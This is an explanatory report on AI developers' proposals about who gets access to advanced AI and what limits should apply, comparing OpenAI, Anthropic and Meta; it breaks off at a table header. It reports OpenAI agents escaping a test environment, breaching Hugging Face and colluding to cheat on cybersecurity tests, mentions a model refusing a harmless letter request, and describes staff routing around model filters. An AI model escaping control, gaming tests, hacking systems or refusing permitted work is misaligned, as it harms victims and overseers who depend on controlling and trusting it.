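# What AI companies propose on safeguards and access as artificial general intelligence approaches

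## What is being proposed, and by whom?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) publish proposals about who should use their systems, which tests the systems must pass, and how far development should go. The most detailed come from the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both say that advanced AI should benefit everyone and that its development needs limits. On 30 November 2026, each published a proposal that would bind its competitors as well as itself.

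Four terms recur in these documents. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at about human level, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in nearly all of that work. A frontier developer is a company that trains models (the trained programs inside products such as ChatGPT) at or near the highest capability of the day. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm from a model, ranging from a chatbot's refusal to answer one question to a decision to delay training the next model.

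AGI is only roughly defined here because the companies have never settled on a definition. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI a weakly defined term and took it to mean a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. A model could meet this description without meeting OpenAI's, because matching people in many fields is easier than outperforming them at most paid work. Altman added in a footnote that he was not changing the definitions used in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, so the term has also had some commercial significance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term "powerful AI".

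The definition of AGI matters for any rule that would take effect "at AGI". Curi and colleagues report that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of AGI's arrival. Under a stricter definition, the same model is a step towards AGI. The proposals of late 2026 mostly avoid this problem by using tests of particular abilities, or other measurements, to decide when a limit applies.

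### Rules for users, for oneself and for everyone

Some proposals concern who may use a model. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted Hugging Face, a company through which developers share AI models and data, to what it calls a "trusted access program". Members can use OpenAI's most capable models without the filters that restrict ordinary customers. Hugging Face had a practical reason to want this access. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's security staff tried to use leading models to study an intrusion into their own network, but the models' filters blocked the work. The staff turned instead to an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Access rules like these distinguish customers by identity and purpose without changing the model's capabilities.

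Other proposals are conditions that a company sets for its own work and can later drop. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wants the time for security and for alignment, which means making a model pursue what its developers intend. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. He presents it and Anthropic's other voluntary measures as an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

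The most far-reaching proposals would limit all developers at once. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their case for shared limits is partly commercial, since common standards would keep a cautious company from being disadvantaged. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and the company says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

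A company can consistently support wide access to existing systems and, for now, strict limits on developing much stronger ones. An argument for one kind of rule does not automatically support another. Checking customers' identities does not prevent a model from causing harm inside the company's own computers, and delaying training does not determine who will get access to the model afterwards.

### From the Charter to "Our principles"

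OpenAI set out its aims in a Charter in 2018, when it was a small research organisation with no mass-market product. The Charter's central commitment was that AGI should benefit everyone, and much of the document dealt with safety and long-term risk, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). *Mission culture values*, an unofficial copy of the Charter, also includes OpenAI's argument that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The tension between safety and advancing capabilities runs through the company's later publications. The copy also warns that safety and security concerns would probably lead OpenAI to publish less of its research in future. OpenAI has since shifted the emphasis of its principles and changed some of the Charter's promises.

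OpenAI first tested that caution publicly with GPT-2, a model that produced text. It announced the model in February 2019 but released only a small version, then released larger ones in steps until the full model came out in November. The company feared that people would misuse the weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model independently. GPT-2 was modest by present standards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes it in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* as arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs.

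Seven years later Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems to the public so that the company and society can learn from each one before the next arrives. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives a scientific justification for this method. The company does not assume that theory alone can predict every problem, so it tests systems in the real world and learns from the results.

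OpenAI concludes more from the GPT-2 episode than it supports, which is that the company overestimated the danger of one weak model. The episode does not establish whether gradual release will reveal the dangers of a far stronger model early enough to act on them. Altman himself writes that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy.

ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, tested the method on a much larger scale. In February 2023, when people around the world were already using it, Altman published "Planning for AGI and beyond", in which he favoured introducing stronger systems gradually and carefully. Hypergrid Business (2023) complained that he was asking for slow release only after springing ChatGPT on the public without warning, just in time for students' final papers. The steps between models were more gradual than the spread of any one model. ChatGPT had reached a million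 users in five days and, by an estimate from analysts at the bank UBS, 100 million by January.

Later in 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made proposals for governing superintelligence. They wanted the public to decide democratically on the limits and goals of such systems and users to have a good deal of control within those limits, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports. They also warned against applying the same standards to much weaker technology. So the idea of common limits is older than the events of 2026, although in 2023 it concerned systems that nobody had built.

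In "Three Observations", published in February 2025, Altman instead favoured more individual empowerment as AGI came closer, while predicting that some safety limits would be unpopular. "Our principles" followed on 26 April 2026 with five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Its stated goal is to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". Heise online observed that OpenAI now treated AI less as a distant prospect and more as a tool already changing work, education and administration, and that the company had shifted its attention toward power and economics.

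Altman still expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, and he could imagine trading some empowerment for more resilience. A few months later, OpenAI said it was in such a period.

### Why the tone changed in 2026

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions, had broken into its network. It did not know who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents were its own and had escaped from a closed environment in which it was testing them. According to The Record, they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI and two outside groups published reports on 26 August, according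 to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that around 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests, and that the attack was part of that effort. OpenAI's report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR's report is the fullest outside account, but it has gaps. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms, limited the inquiry to one week of a two-month episode and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. The investigators also relied heavily on one of the models involved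 to search the records, and they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

OpenAI was not alone. Anthropic and Meta reported smaller incidents with their own agents that summer, according to The Indian Express.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents did the damage during a safety test inside the developer, with no customer involved, so rules about who may use a released model could not have prevented it. Iterative deployment offered little help either, because it relies on lessons from systems already in public use. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes a post by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which he concluded that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm". He expected a capable model with the wrong aims to cause harm during training or internal tests. The article also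 points out that outside testing depends on companies volunteering access to their private models, which gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

In September, days after the release of Astra, Pachocki called for "extreme caution", MyJoyOnline reports. He believed that no laboratory had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep increasing its models' power at full speed for much longer. That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the industry to slow down in improving AI capabilities so that work on risk could keep up.

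The incidents explain only part of the change. The first concern Amodei stated was the speed of progress since about the summer, and Pachocki was also reacting to rapid gains in the models' abilities. The break-in gave outsiders an example of these concerns that they could examine. It did not persuade everyone that slowing down was wise. In the same week as Pachocki's warning, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not.

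In late September the White House obtained a voluntary industry agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories.

The November proposals went further. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested shared limits tied partly to a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, OpenAI published its essay on human control, and Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

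### Where the main companies stand

OpenAI and Anthropic now agree that self-restraint by single companies is not enough. OpenAI describes shared standards built around a common measurement, while Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, asks for legislation and would let regulators block a model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) judges his plan more detailed and more explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but gives much of its space to critics who want an outright ban on superintelligence.

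The other large developers have said less. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reports that Microsoft has a team devoted to what it calls "humanist superintelligence", which the team's leader, Mustafa Suleyman, describes as advanced AI in the service of people. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports doubts about Pachocki's measure from Microsoft's AI chief and from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The researchers' doubts are not a formal Google position.

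| Company | Main position on access | Main position on limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General AI for as many people as possible; approved users only for some capabilities | Shared limits on all frontier developers, which can move as safeguards improve |
| Anthropic | Broad benefits, with safeguards against misuse and controls on chip exports to China | A law that covers testing, outside evaluators and the pace of development |
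| Microsoft | Advanced AI "in service of" people | Safety guardrails alongside new capabilities; its AI chief says different laboratories' prediction scores are not directly comparable |
| Google | Public access to its Gemini models; some smaller models free to download | Signed the voluntary White House accord |
| Meta | Many of its models free to download | Signed the voluntary White House accord |
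| xAI | Public access to its Grok models; some older versions free to download | Signed the voluntary White House accord |

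## Why do developers say everyone should have advanced AI?

In *Three Observations*, published on 9 February 2025, Altman wrote that it is important to move towards individual empowerment as AGI comes closer, meaning that people can use AI for purposes they choose with few restrictions. The other likely path he could see was authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations through mass surveillance. He made this argument in the same sentence as his warning about unpopular safety limits. He also expected OpenAI to give people more control over the technology, partly by releasing more of it openly. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) connected this with his recent admission that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source.

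The threat of surveillance makes the sentence more persuasive, but it supports wide access only indirectly. A government can watch its citizens with AI whether or not they have AI of their own, so access helps only if it lets people expose or resist what the government is doing. A country might also license the strongest systems and remain free, or a few companies might acquire the power that Altman feared governments would take. Fourteen months later, in "Our principles", Altman contrasted a future in which a small handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power in a decentralised way.

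OpenAI's promises about access also grew. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI wanted adults to be free to decide how they use AI, "within broad bounds defined by society", and expected access to become a utility on a par with electricity, clean water or food. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wanted AI to be available to everyone "to use as much as they need" (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). One of the three main goals they set for OpenAI was to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They did not say whether it would be as capable as the automated AI researcher OpenAI wants to build for its own work.

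Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes a similar promise about superintelligence. In Meta's July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that everyone should have a superintelligence that helps them achieve their own goals. By contrast, he claimed, unnamed others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity on "a dole of its output". He expanded the argument a year later in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the longer letter came days after a Meta model hacked another company.

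The companies tend to combine five arguments: people are entitled to choose how they use AI, access will make everyone better off, it will keep power dispersed, it will make society more resilient, and gradual public release will teach everyone how to handle the next system. These arguments have different premises, so a reader can accept some without accepting the others.

### Choice and prosperity

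The argument from autonomy starts from the moral claim that adults should decide for themselves what to do with their lives, and therefore with a tool as general as AI. In Meta's longer letter, Zuckerberg argues that there is no single objective answer to what makes the best life, so neither an AI nor a small group of experts should choose for everyone. He extends this to how models behave, arguing that an agent should share its user's goals, not the values of the company that built it. He complains that a rival's model refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

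No experiment could refute the claim that adults deserve this freedom, but the claim is strongest where users bear the consequences of their own choices, such as when someone asks for blunt career advice. It doesn't entitle anyone to help with breaking into a hospital's computers. OpenAI's "broad bounds" and Zuckerberg's acceptance of "important legal and safety boundaries" both allow for such limits. The disagreement is about how many harmless requests a company should refuse in order to stop a few dangerous ones.

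In the argument from prosperity, the companies say everyone should share in the great wealth they expect AI to create. They also predict that people will create more wealth, and keep a fair part of it, if they have the tools themselves. Altman thinks people with easy-to-use AI and plenty of computing power will find new ways to create value, especially through scientific discovery. Zuckerberg argues that major advances rarely come from established institutions alone, and cites the Wright brothers, Michael Faraday and a youngster in a garage who believed in personal computers. These examples are weak evidence, because we don't know how many other outsiders had similar tools and achieved nothing.

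If people with AI produced much more but their incomes barely rose, that would count against these predictions, because access would have failed to share the gains. Altman does not claim that access is enough. In *Three Observations* he wrote that technology does not seem to produce equality by itself and that the balance of power between capital and labour could easily go wrong. He later added that governments may need to consider new economic models. Zuckerberg is more optimistic about employment and cites "recent statistics", but PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that he identifies no study or dataset.

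### Power, resilience and learning from release

Altman and Pachocki claim that sharing power widely makes societies more resilient, adaptable and free, while concentrating it makes them fragile. Altman has also described the attraction of controlling AI. After someone reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house in April 2026, he wrote that AI has a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things, according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*.

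Zuckerberg makes the case with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he thinks courts would be fairer than they are today. One person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, the same AI would help repair every system. A single business with superintelligence would outcompete all others, while many such businesses would make the economy more dynamic.

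Few people would defend unchecked power, but they may disagree about whether distributing AI will prevent it. The thought experiments do not establish that it will, because they compare one user with everyone and leave out the cases in between. PPC Land notes that access can be broad but unequal, or universal in name while a few customers get most of the computing power. For example, if two litigants both have superintelligent lawyers, one still has a large advantage if they can pay for a thousand times as much of the lawyer's work.

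Zuckerberg also concedes that an AI system that improves itself could conceivably have more intelligence than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. He therefore wants developers to commit the large majority of their computing power to people's own goals. On this account, even if everyone has an agent, the balance of power depends on how companies use the rest of their computing power.

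Resilience means society's ability to withstand and recover from harm done with or by AI. OpenAI takes cybersecurity as its model. The field that grew up to protect the internet included encryption, technical standards, monitoring and emergency response teams. Together, these reduced the risk to a level society could tolerate, which no single policy or company did. Wide access to AI is meant to help in the same way, by letting more people find and repair weaknesses.

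This prediction that defenders will gain more than attackers may hold in some fields and fail in others. A software company that finds a flaw can send a repair to millions of machines, but a newly designed vaccine still needs trials and a factory before it can protect anyone. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage.

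The resilience argument also supports something narrower than access for everyone. Altman's example is protection against engineered diseases through countermeasures that work against any pathogen. Researchers, manufacturers and health agencies would have to develop these and may well need very strong AI to do it, but that does not mean everyone needs it. Zuckerberg holds that the defenders who keep bad actors in check must always have more power and resources than those actors. That is a reason to give defenders better access than other people.

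Iterative deployment adds an argument for early public access. In *Three Observations* Altman wrote that OpenAI launches products early and often, in part to give society and the technology "time to co-evolve". This works only if public use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss while those problems are still small, and if the lessons carry over to the next system. Both conditions can be tested, and Altman himself gives a reason to doubt the second. In "Our principles" he predicts that AI's emergent behaviours, those that appear without developers having planned them, will become increasingly difficult to foresee. If a new system differs greatly from its predecessor, people will learn less about it from experience with the predecessor.

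Zuckerberg takes the argument furthest. He reasons that people will not give sensitive tasks to an agent they distrust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals' interests. But mass adoption would show only that people trust their agents. The agents might still behave badly when nobody is checking, or serve their users well at other people's expense. Developers also do not need to release AI to everyone to learn from its use, because a large and varied group of users would probably reveal most of the same faults.

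### Electricity and cars

Altman and Pachocki open their essay with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. It brought evening light, water pumps, refrigerators and radio, although many of the benefits arrived unevenly. By the end of the century, they write, average lifespan had risen by about 23 years, helped by advances in healthcare and sanitation that electrification often made possible. This is good evidence that a general-purpose technology can do much more good once it is cheap and widespread, often through uses that nobody planned. But people also benefited from electricity they didn't use themselves, such as the power that ran hospitals and waterworks, so the history supports sharing what AI produces at least as well as it supports giving everyone AI.

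At a BlackRock infrastructure conference in March 2026, Altman described intelligence as a utility that "people buy … from us on a meter", as reported in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. He added that people would use it for whatever they wanted, and warned that only the rich would have access if supply fell short, according to The Blaze's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter*. The word "utility" suggests obligations that OpenAI does not have. In many countries an electricity company must serve every household at regulated prices, and it does not restrict what the power is used for. OpenAI sets its own prices, and its models refuse some requests because of their purpose.

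Electricity is also a poor guide to the risks. Unlike electric current, an AI agent makes plans and chooses steps that its user never specified. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. Misuse also differs in scale. Faulty or reckless use of household current may burn down a building, but someone who misuses a capable model can run thousands of copies against thousands of targets.

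Cars are a better comparison because they are obviously dangerous. In a footnote, Altman and Pachocki argue that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them, including seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences, crash testing and roads. They write that the goal was not to stop people from driving, but licensing does stop some people, and crash tests can keep an unsafe car off the market. Amodei uses cars, along with airplanes and drugs, to argue for mandatory testing of frontier models, with the power to block or reverse a release. The analogy supports wide access under rules, but it isn't enough to determine how strict those rules should be.

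It also assumes that accidents are limited and that people can learn from them. Most car crashes injure a few people and leave a wreck for investigators to examine, so societies could add safety rules over decades as the evidence accumulated. An engineered epidemic might do irreversible harm the first time. Cars in crashes also usually had a driver, while an AI agent working on its own may have no one controlling it.

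Zuckerberg relies heavily on historical precedent. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he compares AI to earlier disruptive technologies, which people feared but which let more of them share in prosperity, health and freedom. OpenAI was more careful in November 2025, distinguishing "normal technology", to which society has a chance to adapt, from superintelligence that develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen. It put the AI of that time in the first category and wanted it to spread everywhere with few new rules. It expected ordinary regulation to achieve little for superintelligence. By OpenAI's own account, then, earlier technologies such as electricity and cars are much better guides to the AI of 2025 than to the systems it expects next.

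### When would caution come first?

OpenAI qualifies its case for access. Altman promises users "very broad latitude", but writes that minimising harm will mean erring towards caution under uncertainty and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in. OpenAI also implicitly accepts that its arguments for access can conflict. Altman can imagine trading "some empowerment for more resilience", which makes sense only if giving people more capable AI can leave society less able to cope.

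Altman does not say which capability, incident or measurement would trigger the trade. OpenAI paused in September 2026 for safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), but this is only a partial example because it delayed future systems without taking anything from existing users. The filters that OpenAI applies to ordinary customers and lifts for approved ones are closer to what Altman describes, because they give most people less capability to lower the risk of misuse.

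Meta puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In Meta's longer letter, Zuckerberg writes that individuals should face restrictions only "when truly required". On biological and chemical risks, he wants AI labs to keep reducing the dangers in their models and governments to control the physical materials. He would change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", but PPC Land notes that he gives no threshold, monitoring mechanism or procedure for deciding when to do so.

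Waiting for examples is reasonable for frequent, small harms but is a bad way to handle a harm that might kill a great many people the first time it happens. OpenAI's preference for caution also has a drawback, because some of the evidence for relaxing a restriction can come only from the use that the restriction prevents.

It is even less clear who would decide than what would trigger the decision. Altman wants democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, to settle the key questions. He and Pachocki also favour an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. But Altman promises only that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, which does not commit the company to getting anyone's permission.

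The essay of 30 November 2026 did not resolve this. OpenAI said that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that people should stay in control, and it gave this aim as its reason both to keep building AI and to limit superintelligence. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the company did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments might do. For now, OpenAI decides the trade-off itself unless a law requires otherwise.

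Meta is giving its board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg writes that it is in nobody's interest for him to decide alone. He also acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so the strength of this check depends on whether directors are willing to overrule him.

### Anthropic's different route to wide benefits

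Anthropic puts less weight on giving everyone the strongest models. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Most of the benefits he describes, such as vaccines, treatments for mental illness and better crops, come from what these copies discover or help to organise. When he asks whether everyone will have access to "these technologies", he mainly means the cures.

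He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year. He would consider it a terrible moral failure if AI improved life in rich countries and did little for poor ones. But he is less confident about economic growth and equality than about the inventions, because corruption, weak institutions and distrust of new treatments can get in the way. His argument is partly moral and partly a forecast, and the forecast could fail even if every user had an excellent chatbot.

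Amodei is more doubtful than Altman or Zuckerberg about AI's political effects. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will inherently favour democracy and peace, and he expects it to improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in return for their support. He also sees a role for individual access, and imagines an AI in everyone's pocket that helps dissidents organise and that dictators can't block.

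In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Governments could finance it by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. He asks for equal access to AI in one situation, when the government takes adverse regulatory or legal action against someone. He says that person should have AI at least as capable as the government is allowed to use in the action. This is similar to Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyer, but Amodei would make it a legal right against the state.

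Zuckerberg's complaint about a dole is a serious objection to this approach. People who live on payments from an AI economy depend on whoever controls the AI and the taxes, and a later government can cut the payments. Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and wants legal checks on both as well as more separation of power inside AI companies. Whether such checks would protect people better than an AI of their own depends on how much power a personal AI gives its user.

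## What would equal access mean, and how equal is access now?

How much power a personal AI gives its user depends on how good the model is, how much computing power the user can afford and what they can do with the results. A company can promise wide access without specifying any of these. Equal access is a stronger condition, and it can mean at least four things.

Equal permission means a company lets everyone use its service on the same terms. Equal model quality means everyone gets answers from an equally capable model, including in their own language. Equal computing power means everyone can run the same number of copies of a model for the same amount of time. Equal ability to benefit means people also have the electricity, internet connection, skills and institutions to turn the model's output into something valuable.

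Suppose a student in Malawi and a bank in London both have accounts with the same chatbot. They have equal permission to use it, but the student gets lower-quality answers when writing in Chichewa if the model is weak in that language. The bank can run thousands of copies overnight, while the student soon reaches a daily limit. Even with the same model and limits, the student benefits less if the power keeps failing. AI companies control permission directly and can pay for better models and higher limits, but people's ability to benefit depends mostly on others.

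### What the companies offer

The free version of ChatGPT comes closest to equal permission. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) presents this ad-supported tier as part of the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone. People with no money to spend can use it, but only where OpenAI operates. OpenAI and Anthropic have both excluded China from the countries they serve, for example, and lower prices don't help people in excluded countries. Relying on advertising also gives a company less reason to set generous limits in poor countries, because advertisers generally pay more to reach people with more to spend.

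Users who pay can get a more capable model and more computing power. Anthropic sells its models in classes, and Opus was the most capable class in February 2026. Paid consumer accounts had access to every class, and Opus accounted for 51% of their use, according to the March edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Opus costs developers more per token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Even paying users may switch to a weaker model to avoid reaching their usage limits.

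Cheaper subscriptions give more people the better service, but the same price is much harder to afford in some countries than in others. Based on the income figures in The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026), a year's subscription at $20 a month would take almost 9% of the average annual income in India and less than 0.3% in the United States. Adjusting the price to local incomes would deal with that problem, but subscribers would still have less computing power than firms that pay according to how much they use.

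OpenAI also works with governments, and argues that countries need a systematic way to apply AI. A government could buy subscriptions for all its citizens, giving them the same permission and perhaps the same model. It could also train teachers and extend broadband, which might improve people's ability to benefit in a way that a subscription alone can't. But people would then depend on their government being willing and able to make such a deal.

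OpenAI comes closer to proposing equal computing power when it writes that every individual, business and country needs access to "their own slice of compute". It doesn't say how large the slices should be or whether they should be equal. They are unequal now, as OpenAI reports that the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as the typical user. It attributes the difference to power users applying the most advanced features to more kinds of task. OpenAI calls the gap between what AI can do and what most people get from it the "capability overhang". Skill and habit account for part of this gap, so more computing power alone would not close it.

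Altman made his most egalitarian suggestion earlier, in *Three Observations*, where he was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget" so that they could use a lot of AI. He called the idea strange-sounding and didn't say how large the budget would be, who would fund it or whether people could sell their share. If they could sell, many poor people would probably sell to firms, and the budget would become a form of income support. If they couldn't, people without electricity would own computing power they couldn't use. In either case, the budget would set a minimum for everyone, but richer users could still buy more.

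### Four steps behind

Altman thought a compute budget might be unnecessary, because "relentlessly driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible" could have the same effect. This depends on two claims he makes in the same essay, one about resources and one about prices.

He claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On this view, each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence, so going from 10 to 100 units of resources helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so nobody can directly measure the gain from each tenfold increase, and the claim is best read as one about diminishing returns. The more resources a developer or user already uses, the more they must add to get the same improvement.

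His claim about prices is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.

Suppose a person spends $20 a month on AI and a firm spends $200,000. The firm spends 10,000 times as much, which puts it four steps ahead on a logarithmic scale where each step is a tenfold increase. If prices fall tenfold a year, in four years the person's $20 will buy what the firm's $200,000 buys today. But the firm's $200,000 will then buy what would cost $2 billion today, so the firm will still be four steps ahead. The gap narrows only if the person's spending grows faster than the firm's or extra computing power stops helping.

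Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the use. A parent who wants to understand a child's illness needs an AI that is good enough, and after four years of falling prices they would be able to afford one that only a firm can afford today. But a bidder in an auction needs a better AI than their rivals have, and falling prices don't help with that.

Altman's long-term goal is a "good enough" one: he wants anyone in 2035 to be able to command intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone in 2025. The date fits his price trend. If prices fell tenfold each year for ten years, the same money would buy ten billion times as much, and about eight billion people were alive in 2025. But firms and governments would benefit from the same trend, so everyone could reach the goal while inequality remained just as large.

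The example is a simplification, because Altman's formula covers training a model as well as running it, and customers don't pay to train their own. The developer trains the model once, and then both the person and the firm can use it. The firm's extra money buys longer reasoning and more copies, so its advantage on a single question may be much smaller than four steps.

The advantage may be much larger on work that can be split up, because output then grows in proportion to spending rather than logarithmically. Ten thousand copies of an agent can read 10,000 contracts in the time one copy takes to read one, so the firm gets 10,000 times as much done. Other tasks have a threshold. If finding a flaw in a large program takes $5,000 of computing power, someone with $20 can't find it until the price falls far enough. On tasks such as correcting the spelling in a letter, extra spending soon stops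 helping, so the person and the firm are already equal.

Altman's third observation makes the other two less reassuring. He claims that the social and economic value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", which means that each equal step multiplies value by more than the step before. For example, if the four steps between the person and the firm multiply value by 10, 20, 40 and 80, the firm gets 640,000 times as much value for 10,000 times as much money. As the person and the firm both move up the curve, the same four steps are worth more every year. Altman uses this to explain why investment in AI should keep growing, and does not apply it to differences between users. He also means value to society, and competition may force a firm to pass much of that value on to its customers. Still, if all three observations are right, small differences in intelligence could produce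 very large differences in wealth.

### How fast do prices really fall?

In November 2025, nine months after Altman estimated a tenfold yearly fall in cost, OpenAI said 40-fold per year was a reasonable estimate for the previous few years. At that rate, the person in the example would reach the firm's present level in two and a half years, compared with about 20 years at the rate Altman gives for Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips.

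Altman's evidence is that the price per token fell about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over 15 to 18 months, that is a 28-fold to 55-fold fall per year, so his general estimate is cautious by comparison. However, the evidence is a single comparison between two OpenAI models, and the period ended before agents became a common way to use AI.

It also measures the wrong thing for most users, who want a finished task and pay for however many tokens it takes. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. The report also describes a shift from short chats towards agents that work for a long time on their own. If the price per token fell tenfold in a year, but people switched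 to agents that used five times as many tokens for the same job, the job would cost half as much. If the cost kept halving every year, the person in the example would need more than 13 years to reach the firm's present level.

A fair test of the price claim would therefore fix a task and a standard of quality, then measure the total cost of completing the task to that standard. Altman's comparison does not do this. It is good evidence that old capabilities get cheaper quickly, but much weaker evidence about the cost of the best work available at the time.

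Tasks that use more computing power also tend to be more valuable. Anthropic matched conversations to the occupations that usually do such work, and found that conversations in the best-paid third used about twice as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third. There are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' kind of work used only about a twentieth as many tokens. On the whole, though, someone with a tight limit on computing power would reach it soonest when doing the best-paid work.

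The newest models may stay expensive even as older capabilities get much cheaper. A company can charge what it likes for its latest model, so people who have to wait for prices to fall could always be behind.

### Who uses AI now?

Microsoft publishes the broadest regular estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI tool during a given period. According to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, Microsoft adjusts anonymised data from its own platforms for each country's population, internet use, devices and operating systems. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026) and Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

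| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
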